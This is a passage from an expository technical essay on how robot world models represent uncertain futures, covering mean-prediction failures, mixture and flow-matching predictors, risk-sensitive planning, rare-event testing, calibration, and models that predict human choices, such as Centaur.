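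Expanding the square also gives a cross term, 2(m − ŷ) × E[Y − m | x], which is zero because m is the mean of Y given x. The first term on the right is the variance of the outcome, which no prediction can change. The second is zero only if ŷ = m. More data and a larger network therefore bring the prediction closer to the mean, even if the mean is an outcome that can't occur.

Suppose the robot considers passing at +1, and that it scalds the person if it comes within half a metre. The model predicts a clearance of one metre. The real clearance is two metres half the time and zero the other half. One metre is the correct average, but extra space on one trip doesn't make up for a collision on another. With the earlier costs of 100 for a scald and 5 for late tea, the planner gives passing a cost of 0 and waiting a cost of 5, so it passes. The true expected cost of passing is 50. The same prediction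 makes the middle of the corridor look blocked, although it is the only one of the three paths that is sure to be clear.

Absolute error, which V-JEPA 2-AC uses, has a similar problem. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best single prediction under absolute error is the median. When the person in the corridor is equally likely to step left or right, every position from −1 to +1 gives the same expected loss, so training does not push the prediction away from the middle. If the chance of a step to the right rises to 51%, the best prediction becomes +1, and the forecast omits the 49% chance of a step to the left.

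A model trained to minimize absolute error in an embedding can predict that a person will be nowhere in the room, even when the person is certain to be there. Suppose the embedding has one number for each of three image patches, which is 1 if the person is there and 0 if not, and the person is equally likely to end up in any of the three. Each number is 0 with probability two-thirds, so its median is 0. Predicting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, so the best prediction is 0 for all three patches, which represents an empty room.

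### The most likely future

A model could instead predict the most likely outcome. This always gives a possible future, but it leaves out every less likely one, however bad. Suppose one action has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise loses nothing, while another always loses 5. The first has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, twice that of the second. But its most likely result is no loss, so a planner that receives only the most likely outcome of each action chooses the first. Over 1,000 such decisions, the planner would lose about 10,000 instead of 5,000.

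The forecast would still be right 99% of the time. A test of 50 trials would have a 60% chance of including no losses, so a developer could easily approve the model.

Predicting only the average outcome can miss a rare danger. Suppose a bump tips a cup of tea by 90 degrees in 1% of cases and otherwise leaves it upright, and tea spills when the tilt exceeds 30 degrees. The average tilt is 0.9 degrees, so a prediction based on the average would miss the 1% chance of a spill.

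The cost of the average outcome, c(E[Y]), usually differs from the average cost, E[c(Y)]. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the cost changes linearly with the outcome, which is seldom true of accidents. A model that predicts the cost directly avoids this problem, because its best prediction under squared error is the average cost, which is 10 for the risky action above. A value function can therefore account for rare losses.

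### A bell curve of fixed width

Huang's paper on VJEPA works out what a deterministic JEPA implicitly assumes about uncertainty. Suppose a model gives the next embedding z a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve centred on the prediction ẑ, with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction. Its log loss is

−ln p(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Because σ is fixed, the prediction that minimises this loss also minimises squared error. A deterministic JEPA trained on squared error is therefore equivalent to a Gaussian predictor with the same spread for every situation and action. It cannot represent an empty corridor as more predictable than one where someone is about to move.

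VJEPA's predictor outputs the variance as well as the mean, and it trains on log loss. For the person in the corridor, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of one metre. It still peaks in the middle, and Huang acknowledges that a single Gaussian can average "left" and "right" into an incorrect belief. But it also gives a 24% chance that the person will be within half a metre of +1. Passing there now has an expected penalty of 24, so the planner waits and avoids the accident, even though the distribution has the wrong shape. The probabilities are still inaccurate. The true chance that the person will be near +1 is 50%, and the Gaussian gives the middle a 38% chance of being blocked when the true chance is zero. Mixture models and other predictors that represent the two outcomes separately can correct both errors.

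Huang recommends that planners draw several possible futures from the distribution and average their costs when outcomes branch or when rare outcomes have high costs. The planning algorithm printed in the paper omits this essential averaging. It draws one future for each candidate sequence of actions and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. If ten candidates pass at +1, and each draw has an independent 50% chance of showing a collision, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one draw shows no collision. The planner would then nearly always choose to pass.

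### Harmless noise and dangerous randomness

Huang tested VJEPA on a version of the "noisy TV" problem. The name comes from a thought experiment about an agent that seeks surprises and so never stops watching a television showing static.

In Huang's simulation, each observation was a list of 20 numbers that mixed a signal with a distractor. The signal was four numbers that rotated steadily with small random disturbances, and the distractor drifted at random. At the highest setting, the distractor had about 1.7 times the signal's power. Five models compressed each observation into four numbers, and a probe measured how much of the signal and the distractor those numbers captured. The table gives results at the highest setting, with 1 meaning perfect recovery and 0 meaning none.

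| Model | Training task | Signal | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Reconstruct the current observation | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Autoregressive model | Predict the next observation | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Deterministic JEPA | Predict the next embedding | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| VJEPA | Predict a distribution over embeddings | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| BJEPA (VJEPA with a prior for goals or constraints) | Predict a distribution over embeddings | 0.84 | 0.24 |

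Without the distractor, the autoencoder and the autoregressive model recovered the signal almost perfectly. The experiment therefore supports the argument that predicting embeddings helps a model ignore noise.

The simulation doesn't show that predicting a distribution helps, since the deterministic JEPA scored highest. Huang suggests that VJEPA sometimes did slightly worse because a Gaussian has only one peak. That seems unlikely here, because everything in the simulation was linear and Gaussian, so one peak was the right shape. The simulation also had no actions, costs or branching futures, so it couldn't test whether predicting a distribution leads to safer decisions.

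But as described earlier, a prediction loss can also favour an encoder that leaves out an unpredictable sidestep. The encoder may still learn to keep the sidestep while discarding static, because the person stays where they stepped and their new position helps to predict later images, whereas one frame of static doesn't help to predict the next.

A random event matters for safety if the cost of an available action depends on it. The cost of passing at +1 is the same whatever form the static takes, but it changes from 0 to 100 depending on the direction of the step. The prediction loss contains no information about these costs, so engineers have to add that information, for example by tying the embedding to measured positions as described earlier.

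### Evidence from games

MuZero, the game-playing program, originally used a model that predicted only one result for each action. This is correct for Go and chess as long as the search includes both players' moves.

In *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021), Ozair, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a model assumes that each action has one predictable outcome and the assumption is wrong. They hid the opponent's chess moves from MuZero, so the result of each MuZero move included a reply it could not predict. MuZero then played far worse against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and more search made its results even worse.

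Ozair and colleagues then trained a model to represent the possible replies with a set of codes and to predict the probability of each code. The new program searched over these codes as well as its own moves. It played as well as the version of MuZero that saw both sides' moves, but only when the search assumed that the opponent would choose the replies worst for the program. When the search used the predicted probabilities without that assumption, the program played less well, and more search didn't seem to help. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned from human players of widely varying strength, who may play quite differently from Stockfish. A robot that learned to predict people's movements from recordings of careful adults could similarly mispredict how children move.

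Stochastic MuZero, described in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022), extended the approach to games with dice and other random events. It divides each transition into two steps. The player's action first leads to an *afterstate*, and a chance outcome then leads to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice. During the search, the program chooses among actions at each state and draws a chance outcome at each afterstate, using the model's predicted probabilities.

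The model has to learn what the chance outcomes are. During training, an encoder network receives the next observation and assigns it one code from a fixed list. The rest of the model learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate, without access to that observation. The trained model used 21 codes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go.

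Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero in the puzzle game 2048, in which a random new tile appears after every move. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster level of the program GNUbg while searching far fewer positions than the several million that GNUbg searches on average at that level. It matched MuZero in Go, which has no randomness, so allowing for chance did not hurt its performance there.

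Later comparisons were less favourable. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) describes Stochastic MuZero's average score of about 510,000 points as comparable to other learning algorithms' scores. *LightZero* (2023), a benchmark for programs of this type, found that Stochastic MuZero was only marginally better than MuZero at 2048, and that its performance began to reach limits when the number of possible new tiles rose from two to five.

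*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already tried to explain why MuZero did surprisingly well in some random environments. MuZero's value estimate for the first action is an average over everything that may follow, so it can be correct even if the model doesn't represent chance outcomes. The errors begin with the second action. Suppose a model is trained on recordings in which operators always approached a person, saw which way the person stepped, and passed on the other side. The recordings contain no collisions after "approach, then pass on the left", so the model predicts that this plan never causes one. A robot that commits to the plan in advance will hit the person half the time. The direction of the step is a confounder because it affected both the operators' second action and its result. To evaluate the first action correctly, a planner must choose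 a second action for each possible step and average the results.

Chance outcomes add branches to the search tree, so the search can't look as far ahead with the same amount of computation. Researchers have continued to develop the design anyway. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a successor, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, that keeps the afterstates and trains more efficiently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still describes standard MuZero as strongest in settings that are deterministic or effectively so.

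### When one prediction is enough

Huang proves that planning with the mean is sometimes as good as planning with the whole distribution. Suppose the cost of an action a is the squared distance between the outcome Y and a goal g, plus a fixed cost r(a) for the action itself. If m_a is the average outcome of the action, the expected cost is

(m_a − g)² + Var(Y | a) + r(a)

A planner that uses only the mean leaves out the variance. If the variance is the same for every action, this doesn't change their ranking, so the planner still chooses the best one. Huang states the theorem for Gaussian outcomes, but this part of the proof uses only the mean and the variance, so it also holds for branching futures. The average failed in the corridor because the penalty jumped from 0 to 100 at half a metre. A squared distance to a goal can't express a rule such as "stay half a metre away from the person".

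The variance often depends on the action as well. Suppose the robot stops at the table on average whether it drives fast or slowly, but the standard deviation is 0.5 metres when it drives fast and 0.1 metres when it drives slowly. The expected squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01. A model that predicts only the mean gives both actions an error of zero, so even a small penalty for late tea would make the planner choose to drive fast. For plans with several steps, the theorem requires that the robot's actions don't affect the uncertainty at any later step, which is unlikely when people nearby react to the robot.

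A single prediction can also be good enough when the randomness is small compared with the safety margin. If a robot arm always stops within a few millimetres of its predicted position and the nearest person is a metre away, the exact distribution of stopping positions hardly matters.

Frequent replanning can help too, if the robot can detect which outcome is happening in time to respond. The tea robot could approach slowly, watch which way the person steps, and pass on the other side. An accurate estimate of its stopping distance would then matter more than a forecast of the step. But if the cup can tip faster than the robot can react, the planner has to estimate the probability of a spill before the robot moves.

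## Predicting several possible futures

To estimate the probability of a spill in advance, a planner needs a model that predicts several possible futures and how likely each one is. Four designs are in use for this, and they differ in which probability distributions they can represent and how much computation they need.

### Random latent variables

Dreamer's models split the internal state into two parts: h, a deterministic summary of the past, and z, a code that the model draws at random. Kaplowitz and colleagues use this kind of state in their model for teams of agents, where two networks produce probabilities for z. The *prior*, p(z | h), receives only h, while the *posterior*, q(z | h, e), also receives e, the embedding of the newest observation.

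Suppose the posterior has learned to output code 3 when the person in the robot's path has stepped left and code 7 when they have stepped right. The prior has to predict the code without that observation. A term in the loss penalises the mismatch between the two networks:

Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z)]

When the posterior is certain of the code, this reduces to the log loss, −ln p for that code. The prior therefore learns the true probabilities, here 50% for each code. A rollout has no new observations, so the model draws every code from the prior. The person then steps left in some rollouts and right in others. Later values of h depend on the codes already drawn, so the person can stay on the side they stepped to.

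Combinations of codes can represent a distribution over futures of almost any shape, and a rollout takes little more compute than in a deterministic model. But the planner usually has to estimate the probability of harm by counting the rollouts in which it occurs. If a plan causes a scald once in 1,000 times, there is an 88% chance that none of 128 rollouts will show one. Like a JEPA's prediction loss, the mismatch term also rewards the model for discarding information it can't predict, although Dreamer's image loss works against this.

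### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture model outputs several bell curves at once. For K curves, the predicted distribution of the next embedding is

p(z′ | z, a) = Σ π_k × N(z′; μ_k, Σ_k)

Here μ_k is the centre of curve k, the covariance matrix Σ_k gives its spread, and π_k is its probability. For the person in the corridor, two narrow curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a probability of 0.5, describe the future almost exactly. The single bell curve in the earlier example peaked in the middle, where the person would not be.

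The idea dates from 1994, and Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 world model used it. With this method, unlike with random codes, an inspector can read the alternatives and their probabilities directly from the output. But developers have to choose K in advance, and if K is too small, the model merges distinct futures. Describing the full spread is also impractical for long embeddings. V-JEPA 2-AC uses 360,448 numbers per frame, and a table of how each varies with every other would have about 130 billion entries. Developers therefore usually give each number its own variance and ignore the correlations within a curve.

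*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) replaces the single Gaussian (bell curve) of the earlier VJEPA with a mixture and tests it on a simulated process with two known branches. The energy distance, which is zero when two distributions match, was 0.87 for a model that predicts one future, 0.19 for a single Gaussian with as many parameters as the mixture, and 0.002 for the mixture. When Huang moved the branches so close together that they overlapped, the single Gaussian did just as well, so the mixture is useful only where the possible futures are clearly separate.

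### One model, two planners

Huang's main experiment tested whether a better distribution leads to better decisions. A robot, represented by a point, takes 12 steps to move past a round obstacle of radius 0.18. The planner chooses a single steering value, u. The robot then randomly follows one of two curved routes, which pass the obstacle's centre at heights of about u + 0.24 and u − 0.24. The penalty is the length of the path, plus 8 for a collision.

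The simulator's formulas show why the average route is misleading. With u = 0.22, the routes pass 0.46 above the obstacle's centre and 0.02 below it. Their average, weighted by probability, passes 0.183 above the centre and just clears the obstacle, but the robot takes the lower route 58% of the time, and that route goes through the obstacle. With u = 0, the routes pass 0.24 above and 0.24 below the centre, so both clear the obstacle, but their average goes through it. A planner that uses the average therefore rejects this safe, short option.

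The table gives averages over five training runs. The first four rows use the same trained mixture model.

| What the planner used | Collisions | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, mean prediction only | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Mixture, expected cost over the whole distribution | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| Mixture, collision probability limited to 5% | 0.95% | 1.16 |
| Mixture, average of the worst 10% of outcomes | 0.16% | 1.17 |
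| Model that predicts one future | 55.9% | 1.20 |
| Single Gaussian, expected cost | 0.00% | 1.45 |
| Two weighted routes without spread, expected cost | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| The simulator itself, expected cost | 0.18% | 1.16 |

A good model is therefore not enough if the planner uses only the average of its predictions. A harsher cost function does not help either. When Huang raised the collision penalty in steps from 2 to 16, the planner that used the average still collided about 56% of the time, because the average path contained no collision to penalise.

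With a single Gaussian, the planner avoided collisions by taking a path about 25% longer. The Gaussian assigned probability to the whole region between the two routes, so only a wide detour looked safe. This error is tolerable in open space, but in a corridor with no room for a detour, the same planner might never find an acceptable path.

The planner in the seventh row had the opposite problem. Its model predicted both routes and their probabilities but treated each route as a line with no spread. Routes that barely cleared the obstacle looked safe, and small disturbances then pushed the robot into it.

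### Keeping each future consistent

A model can predict the right probabilities for each frame and still predict the wrong probabilities for whole sequences. Suppose the person is equally likely to go left or right, and then stays on that side for the next five frames. A model that gives each side a 50% chance in every frame is right about each frame. But if it draws each frame separately, the person usually jumps from side to side, and appears on the right in at least one frame in 97% of the samples. The same is true of the left. A planner using these samples would find both sides blocked almost every time, when each is actually clear half the time.

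Huang tested this with a simulated object that turns downwards, goes straight or turns upwards over ten frames. One model chose among its three bell curves separately for each frame, while the other chose once for the whole sequence. Both models placed the three alternatives correctly in each frame and had similarly small errors in their probabilities. But 99.6% of the first model's sampled sequences switched between alternatives, compared with none of the second model's. Choosing once also reduced the energy distance to the true distribution of sequences from 0.62 to 0.015.

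A related inconsistency is that predicting step 12 directly can give a different forecast from applying a one-step model 12 times. Huang added a penalty for this disagreement. In the navigation test, the penalty reduced the disagreement by 22% but raised the average error in the probabilities of the two routes from 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points. The collision rate was 0.25% with and without the penalty.

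All of these worlds are very simple. The navigation model received the robot's exact position instead of a camera image, and its main network had about 30,000 parameters. The 8,000 training examples covered the full range of steering choices evenly, unlike the recordings of careful operators. Huang also set the number of bell curves to the true number of alternatives, two or three, and none was rare. Huang acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to recover rare futures and that the complete system still needs to be tested with a learned encoder on natural video or a real robot. The experiments are good evidence that planning with the mean can fail badly, but they provide little evidence about how well a mixture would describe a real scene such as a kitchen.

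### Weighted branches on real roads

A model can also output a short list of complete futures, each with a probability. *Branch-JEPA* (Song, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses six. An encoder turns a traffic scene into one embedding, and six small networks each predict a different future embedding from it. Another network assigns the probabilities, and a shared decoder turns each future embedding into a path.

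Training such a list is harder than it looks, because all six branches may drift towards the same prediction. One remedy is to adjust only the branch that came closest to what happened, which keeps the branches apart but doesn't directly score the list as a whole. The other is the Energy Score:

Σ π_k d(x_k, y) − ½ Σ Σ π_k π_l d(x_k, x_l)

The first term is the average distance from the predicted futures x_k to the real one, y. The second lowers the score as the predictions get farther apart, and lower scores are better. In the corridor, a single prediction in the middle always scores 1. Two branches at −1 and +1, with equal probabilities, score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the two branches are identical, the second term is zero. On average, no distribution scores better than the true one.

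Song and colleagues tested the design on Argoverse 2, a collection of recordings from real roads. Each model used a map and five seconds of traffic to predict one road user's path over the next six seconds, in 24,988 scenes not used in training. The last column of the table shows errors in the predicted probabilities of stopping, going straight, turning left and turning right.

| Model | Energy Score | Manoeuvre error |
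|---|---|---|
| One future | 2.84 | 0.121 |
| Gaussian mixture, scored on its six centres only | 2.38 | 0.101 |
| Six branches, only the closest one adjusted | 2.22 | 0.094 |
| One future embedding, decoded into six paths | 2.11 | 0.096 |
| Six branches, equal probabilities | 2.10 | 0.093 |
| Six branches, learned probabilities | 2.08 | 0.092 |

Most of the improvement comes from predicting six paths instead of one. Branching within the embedding, rather than in the decoder, lowered the score by only another 2%, but did so in all five training runs. The comparison with the mixture is not quite fair because the scoring ignored the spread of the mixture's bell curves.

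The learned probabilities lowered the Energy Score by only about 1% compared with giving each of the six branches equal probability, but the score greatly understates how much a planner needs them. With equal probabilities, a planner would treat a 1-in-1,000 collision as a 17% risk if one branch showed it, and as impossible if none did. Six branches also leave little room for rare events, because using a branch for a common variation usually improves the average score more.

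Producing the list takes little time. A batch of 64 scenes took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for the model that predicts one future. About 99.3% of the predicted positions, weighted by probability, were inside the map's drivable areas. But Song and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't test for collisions, and they did not use the predictions to control a vehicle. On the driving data, the model takes no action as input, so it doesn't predict how traffic would respond to a particular manoeuvre.

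### Flow matching in embedding space

Flow matching doesn't limit the number of futures in advance. It trains a network to turn random noise into a possible future by many small steps. For each training example, the program draws a noise vector x₀, takes the embedding x₁ of the real future, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x₀ + τ x₁

The network takes x_τ, τ and the recent past as input, and learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, by minimizing squared error. To generate a future, the program samples new noise at τ = 0 and follows the predicted directions until τ = 1.

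Squared error still produces an average, but here it is the average direction at one point along the way. In the corridor, the starting noise gives no information about which way the person will step, so the first direction points to the middle. After a few small steps, a point that began on the right is still on the right, and most training lines through that region end at +1, so the predicted direction there points towards +1. On the left, it points towards −1. Covering the whole distance in one step would end in the middle, at the conditional mean. Flow matching therefore needs many steps, and the computation they take is its main drawback.

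Porcher and colleagues built FlowWM by applying the method to embeddings from DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder. They first tested it on two shapes moving in a box. When a shape hits a wall, it either bounces normally or reverses direction, with equal probability. Every possible future could be listed, so they could check both whether FlowWM's samples were possible and whether any future was missing. FlowWM's combined error was 4.3, compared with 17.1 for a deterministic model with the same architecture and 14.4 for an earlier model that also generates random futures in embedding space. Even a perfect prediction would have scored 1.0, because reading positions from embeddings introduces some error.

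Another test used real driving video from Waymo. Each model received four frames and predicted the embeddings of the next 12, which cover 1.2 seconds. An object detector then searched the predicted embeddings for large vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its accuracy, on a scale to 100, was 20.9 for FlowWM, 16.5 for the earlier random model and 15.2 for the deterministic one. With the embeddings of the real future, it was 65.1, so even 1.2 seconds ahead, most of what the detector could have found was missing from the predictions or in the wrong place.

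The scoring also favours models that generate several futures. Porcher and colleagues took three samples from each random model and kept the best result, while deterministic models got only one attempt because they produce the same future every time. A planner can't choose the best of three forecasts this way, because it has to act before it knows the outcome. FlowWM also had help from the detector during training. Without that help, it scored 20.1.

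FlowWM needs 50 passes through the network to generate each set of future frames, whereas a deterministic model needs one. A planner comparing 300 plans with 100 futures each would need 1.5 million passes. The samples also come without probabilities, so the planner has to estimate them by counting samples, as with random codes. FlowWM doesn't yet take actions as input. Porcher and colleagues list action-conditioned prediction and planning with sampled futures as open problems.

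### How a planner can use a distribution

A planner still has to use the distribution to choose an action. Suppose the tea robot can pass close to a person, make a detour or wait. Passing close has no penalty 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it causes a scald, which has a penalty of 100. The detour has a penalty of 3 because the tea is a little late, and it causes a scald once in 2,000 times. Waiting always has a penalty of 5.

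| | Pass close | Detour | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.0 | 3.05 | 5 |
| Probability of a scald | 1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes | 20 | 4 | 5 |

A planner that minimises *expected cost* passes close to the person. If that seems wrong, the cost assigned to a scald may be too low. Raising it to 1,000 gives passing close an expected cost of 10, so the planner chooses the detour. The method is sound if someone can say how many late cups of tea are as bad as one scald, but few people would want to choose that number.

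A *chance constraint* avoids the question by limiting the probability of failure. With a limit of 0.1%, the planner rules out passing close and takes the detour, the lower-cost of the other two actions. The limit ignores severity, so a scalded finger and a scalded face count the same unless engineers set separate limits. The planner also has no reason to reduce the probability of failure further once it meets the limit. In Huang's navigation test, the planner with a 5% limit had nearly four times as many collisions as the one that minimised expected cost.

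*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst cases. The engineer chooses the fraction, here 5%. When passing close, a fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes are scalds, so the average is 20, and the planner again chooses the detour. If the engineer had chosen the worst 50% instead, the average would have been 2, and the planner would have chosen to pass close. *RCSP* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, describes how to estimate CVaR by sorting simulated outcomes by risk and averaging the worst ones. With 100 samples and a fraction of 5%, the estimate depends on only five outcomes. The paper also says that its guarantee holds within the model, and not in the real environment if the model is wrong.

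Applying CVaR to each step can give a different result from applying it to the whole trip. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it to each step, which lets engineers make almost any existing planner sensitive to risk by changing only the cost. But it warns that this can understate the risk when costs at different steps are strongly correlated. Suppose 5% of floors are wet, the robot finds out as it enters, and a wet floor adds a cost of 1 at each of ten steps. Once the robot has entered, it knows the cost of each step, so CVaR at each step equals the ordinary cost. Before entry, the planner therefore estimates an added cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while the average over the worst 10% of whole trips is 5.

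Wang and colleagues conclude that none of these rules is best in general. A chance constraint needs credible probabilities, and CVaR needs a good estimate of the tail, the rare and harmful end of the distribution. A third option is to plan for the worst case within a set of plausible models, as the chess program did when it assumed the most damaging replies. The choice of set then has to be justified, because a set that is too small leaves out the real danger and one that is too large keeps the robot from moving at all.

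### How many trials a rare harm needs

Suppose a robot completes n independent trips without a scald. If the true probability of a scald is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this record at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since ln 0.05 is about −3, p is about 3/n. So 300 trips without a scald show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trips without a scald, or 1,000 hours of driving at two minutes a trip. If one scald occurs, it takes about 47,000 trips.

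The trips also have to be independent and representative. If all 30,000 trips take place in ten homes, and one home in 100 has a glass door that the camera can't detect, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten has one. To show that fewer than 1% of homes have such a door, the developer needs about 300 homes, however many trips the robot makes in each. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the earlier trips tested a different system.

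Training data can also lack rare events. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per trip has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 recorded trips. If it doesn't appear, a model using any of the four designs has no direct evidence to distinguish it from an impossible event.

Simulation can supply more examples. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how developers use world models to simulate collisions, sudden braking and bad weather, which would be impractical or unethical to stage on real roads. This is a good way to find failures, but 30,000 simulated trips without a failure only bound the failure rate in the simulator. If the simulated children never run, those trips provide no evidence about failures involving running children.

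Engineers can run fewer full trials by measuring the parts of an accident separately. If a person steps into the robot's path on 1 trip in 100, and the robot fails to stop in 1 of 100 such cases, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. About 300 trials without the event would be enough to show that either rate is below 1%. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the robot's stopping is tested in the same kind of situation in which people step into its path. For example, people may step out suddenly just when the robot is moving fastest.

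### Calibration when conditions change

A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. To test this, an engineer collects the trips for which the model predicted a risk of about 10% and checks whether about 10% of them ended badly. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If people step left half the time, a model that always predicts a 50% chance of a left step is perfectly calibrated, but it is less useful than a model that can predict most steps from where the person is looking.

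A calibration error that seems small can be too large for safety. In Huang's navigation test, the mixture's predicted collision probabilities differed from the observed rates by about two percentage points on average. That error is minor when the predicted risk is 50%, but it is 20 times a risk limit of 0.1%. Checking predictions of 0.1% directly is slow, because 1,000 trips with that risk should produce only about one collision.

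A model that passes the test in one setting can also fail it in another. Predictions calibrated on adults in an office may be wrong for children in a nursery. Using the model to choose actions can also make it fail. In the delivery example, a model that predicted collisions from speed alone would be well calibrated on the operators' trips, but not after a planner used it to choose the speed. Engineers need to test calibration on trips where the planner chose the actions, starting with cold water, and repeat the test when the robot moves to a different kind of building.

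### Ensembles as a measure of ignorance

None of the four designs reliably shows when a prediction has little basis in the training data. Huang notes that a mixture's spread doesn't separate randomness in the outcome from gaps in what the model has learned, even when the spread is divided into variation within and between alternatives. For example, a mixture trained only on movement at walking pace will still return precise-looking probabilities for running, although it has no data at that speed.

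Engineers can instead compare the predictions of an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Suppose five networks estimate the risk of a spill as 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 2% at walking pace, and as 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 40% at a run. The average for running is about 14%, but the disagreement is more informative because it shows that the recordings aren't enough to determine the risk. The robot can then slow down or ask for help, and engineers can arrange a test with cold water.

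Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one. Developers can reduce this by having the models share an encoder, but sharing removes some of the benefit of using several. If the encoder has dropped the steam above the cup, all five models lack that information and may predict that the tea is cold. Even fully separate models can share an error if they were trained on the same recordings. Disagreement among the models is therefore a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that a prediction is right, as Young's result also implies.

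### Systems in which small errors grow

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow roughly exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and the growth rate is λ, the error after time t is about e₀ × e^(λt). Weather is the standard example, and splashing liquids can behave similarly.

If the error starts at one millimetre and doubles every second, it reaches about one metre after ten seconds. A sensor 1,000 times more precise extends the forecast by only about another ten seconds. An imperfect model reaches this limit sooner, but the limit applies even to a perfect model of the physics because it comes from measuring the starting state.

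A predicted distribution of outcomes can remain useful further into the future than an exact forecast. Weather services run the same model from many slightly different starting states and count how many of the runs produce rain. They also call this an ensemble, but it measures the effect of uncertain starting conditions, not disagreement between separately trained models. Far enough ahead, the runs spread over the full range of possible weather, and the forecast is no better than the long-run frequency of rain.

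A robot can often avoid depending on such a forecast. If it measures and corrects the cup's tilt ten times a second, errors have only a tenth of a second to grow between measurements. Engineers can also put a lid on the cup, so the robot doesn't need to predict exactly how the tea will move.

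## Predicting what people want

In the tea example, an engineer set a penalty of 100 for a scald and 5 for late tea. But an engineer can't set every penalty in advance, because one guest wants tea, another wants water and a third wants the robot to leave. The robot has to work out each guest's preferences from what they do and say.

### Doing, saying and wanting

What a person wants is easily confused with what they will do and what they will say or approve of. Suppose a guest walks to the kettle out of habit. A robot offers her tea, and she says "lovely" out of politeness, but she would rather have water. A model could correctly predict her walk to the kettle and her answer without predicting that she would prefer water.

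Supervised training works for actions and answers because recordings contain the labels. A camera records where the guest walked and a microphone records what she said, but no sensor records what she wanted. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. By this definition, people have values about outcomes they have never thought about, so no recording could contain most of the labels. If the guest rates her drink after tasting it, the recording contains what she said about the drink rather than how she judged it.

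Developers often use approval as a substitute for wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, trains chatbots on people's ratings. Approval is also a poor guide to behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In three families of models, the post-trained versions predicted people's choices in psychology experiments less accurately than the originals, whatever the model's size or the type of post-training. One likely reason is that people make mistakes that they would not approve of in an assistant.

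### How well models predict choices

The largest attempt to predict what people will do is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They first rewrote each experiment as text, such as a description of two slot machines followed by a list of the participant's choices and the points each one earned. The training used log loss on the participants' choices only.

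The table gives the log loss on new data (lower is better). Psychologists designed the specialised models for each type of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

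A log loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64% (geometric mean), compared with 57% for a loss of 0.56. Centaur is therefore clearly better than its rivals but still often wrong about individual choices.

Liu and Ding (2025) conclude in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns instead of understanding the task. They replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur didn't follow the order and still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models did. But the rest of the prompt still showed that the participant wasn't always choosing J, so a good predictor of that person's choices shouldn't have followed the order either. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human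 thinking?* that the study shifts the burden of proof to Centaur's defenders but doesn't refute the wider research programme.

A larger test supports the defenders on this point. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data and removed different parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the predictions became worse than guessing, so the models do depend on what participants saw.

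In Oh and Gobet's tests on new participants in familiar experiments, all 14 models beat the best language model without this training, and one with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the 14 beat that language model. This limit matters more for a robot, because a kitchen is much less like the training data than another psychology experiment is.

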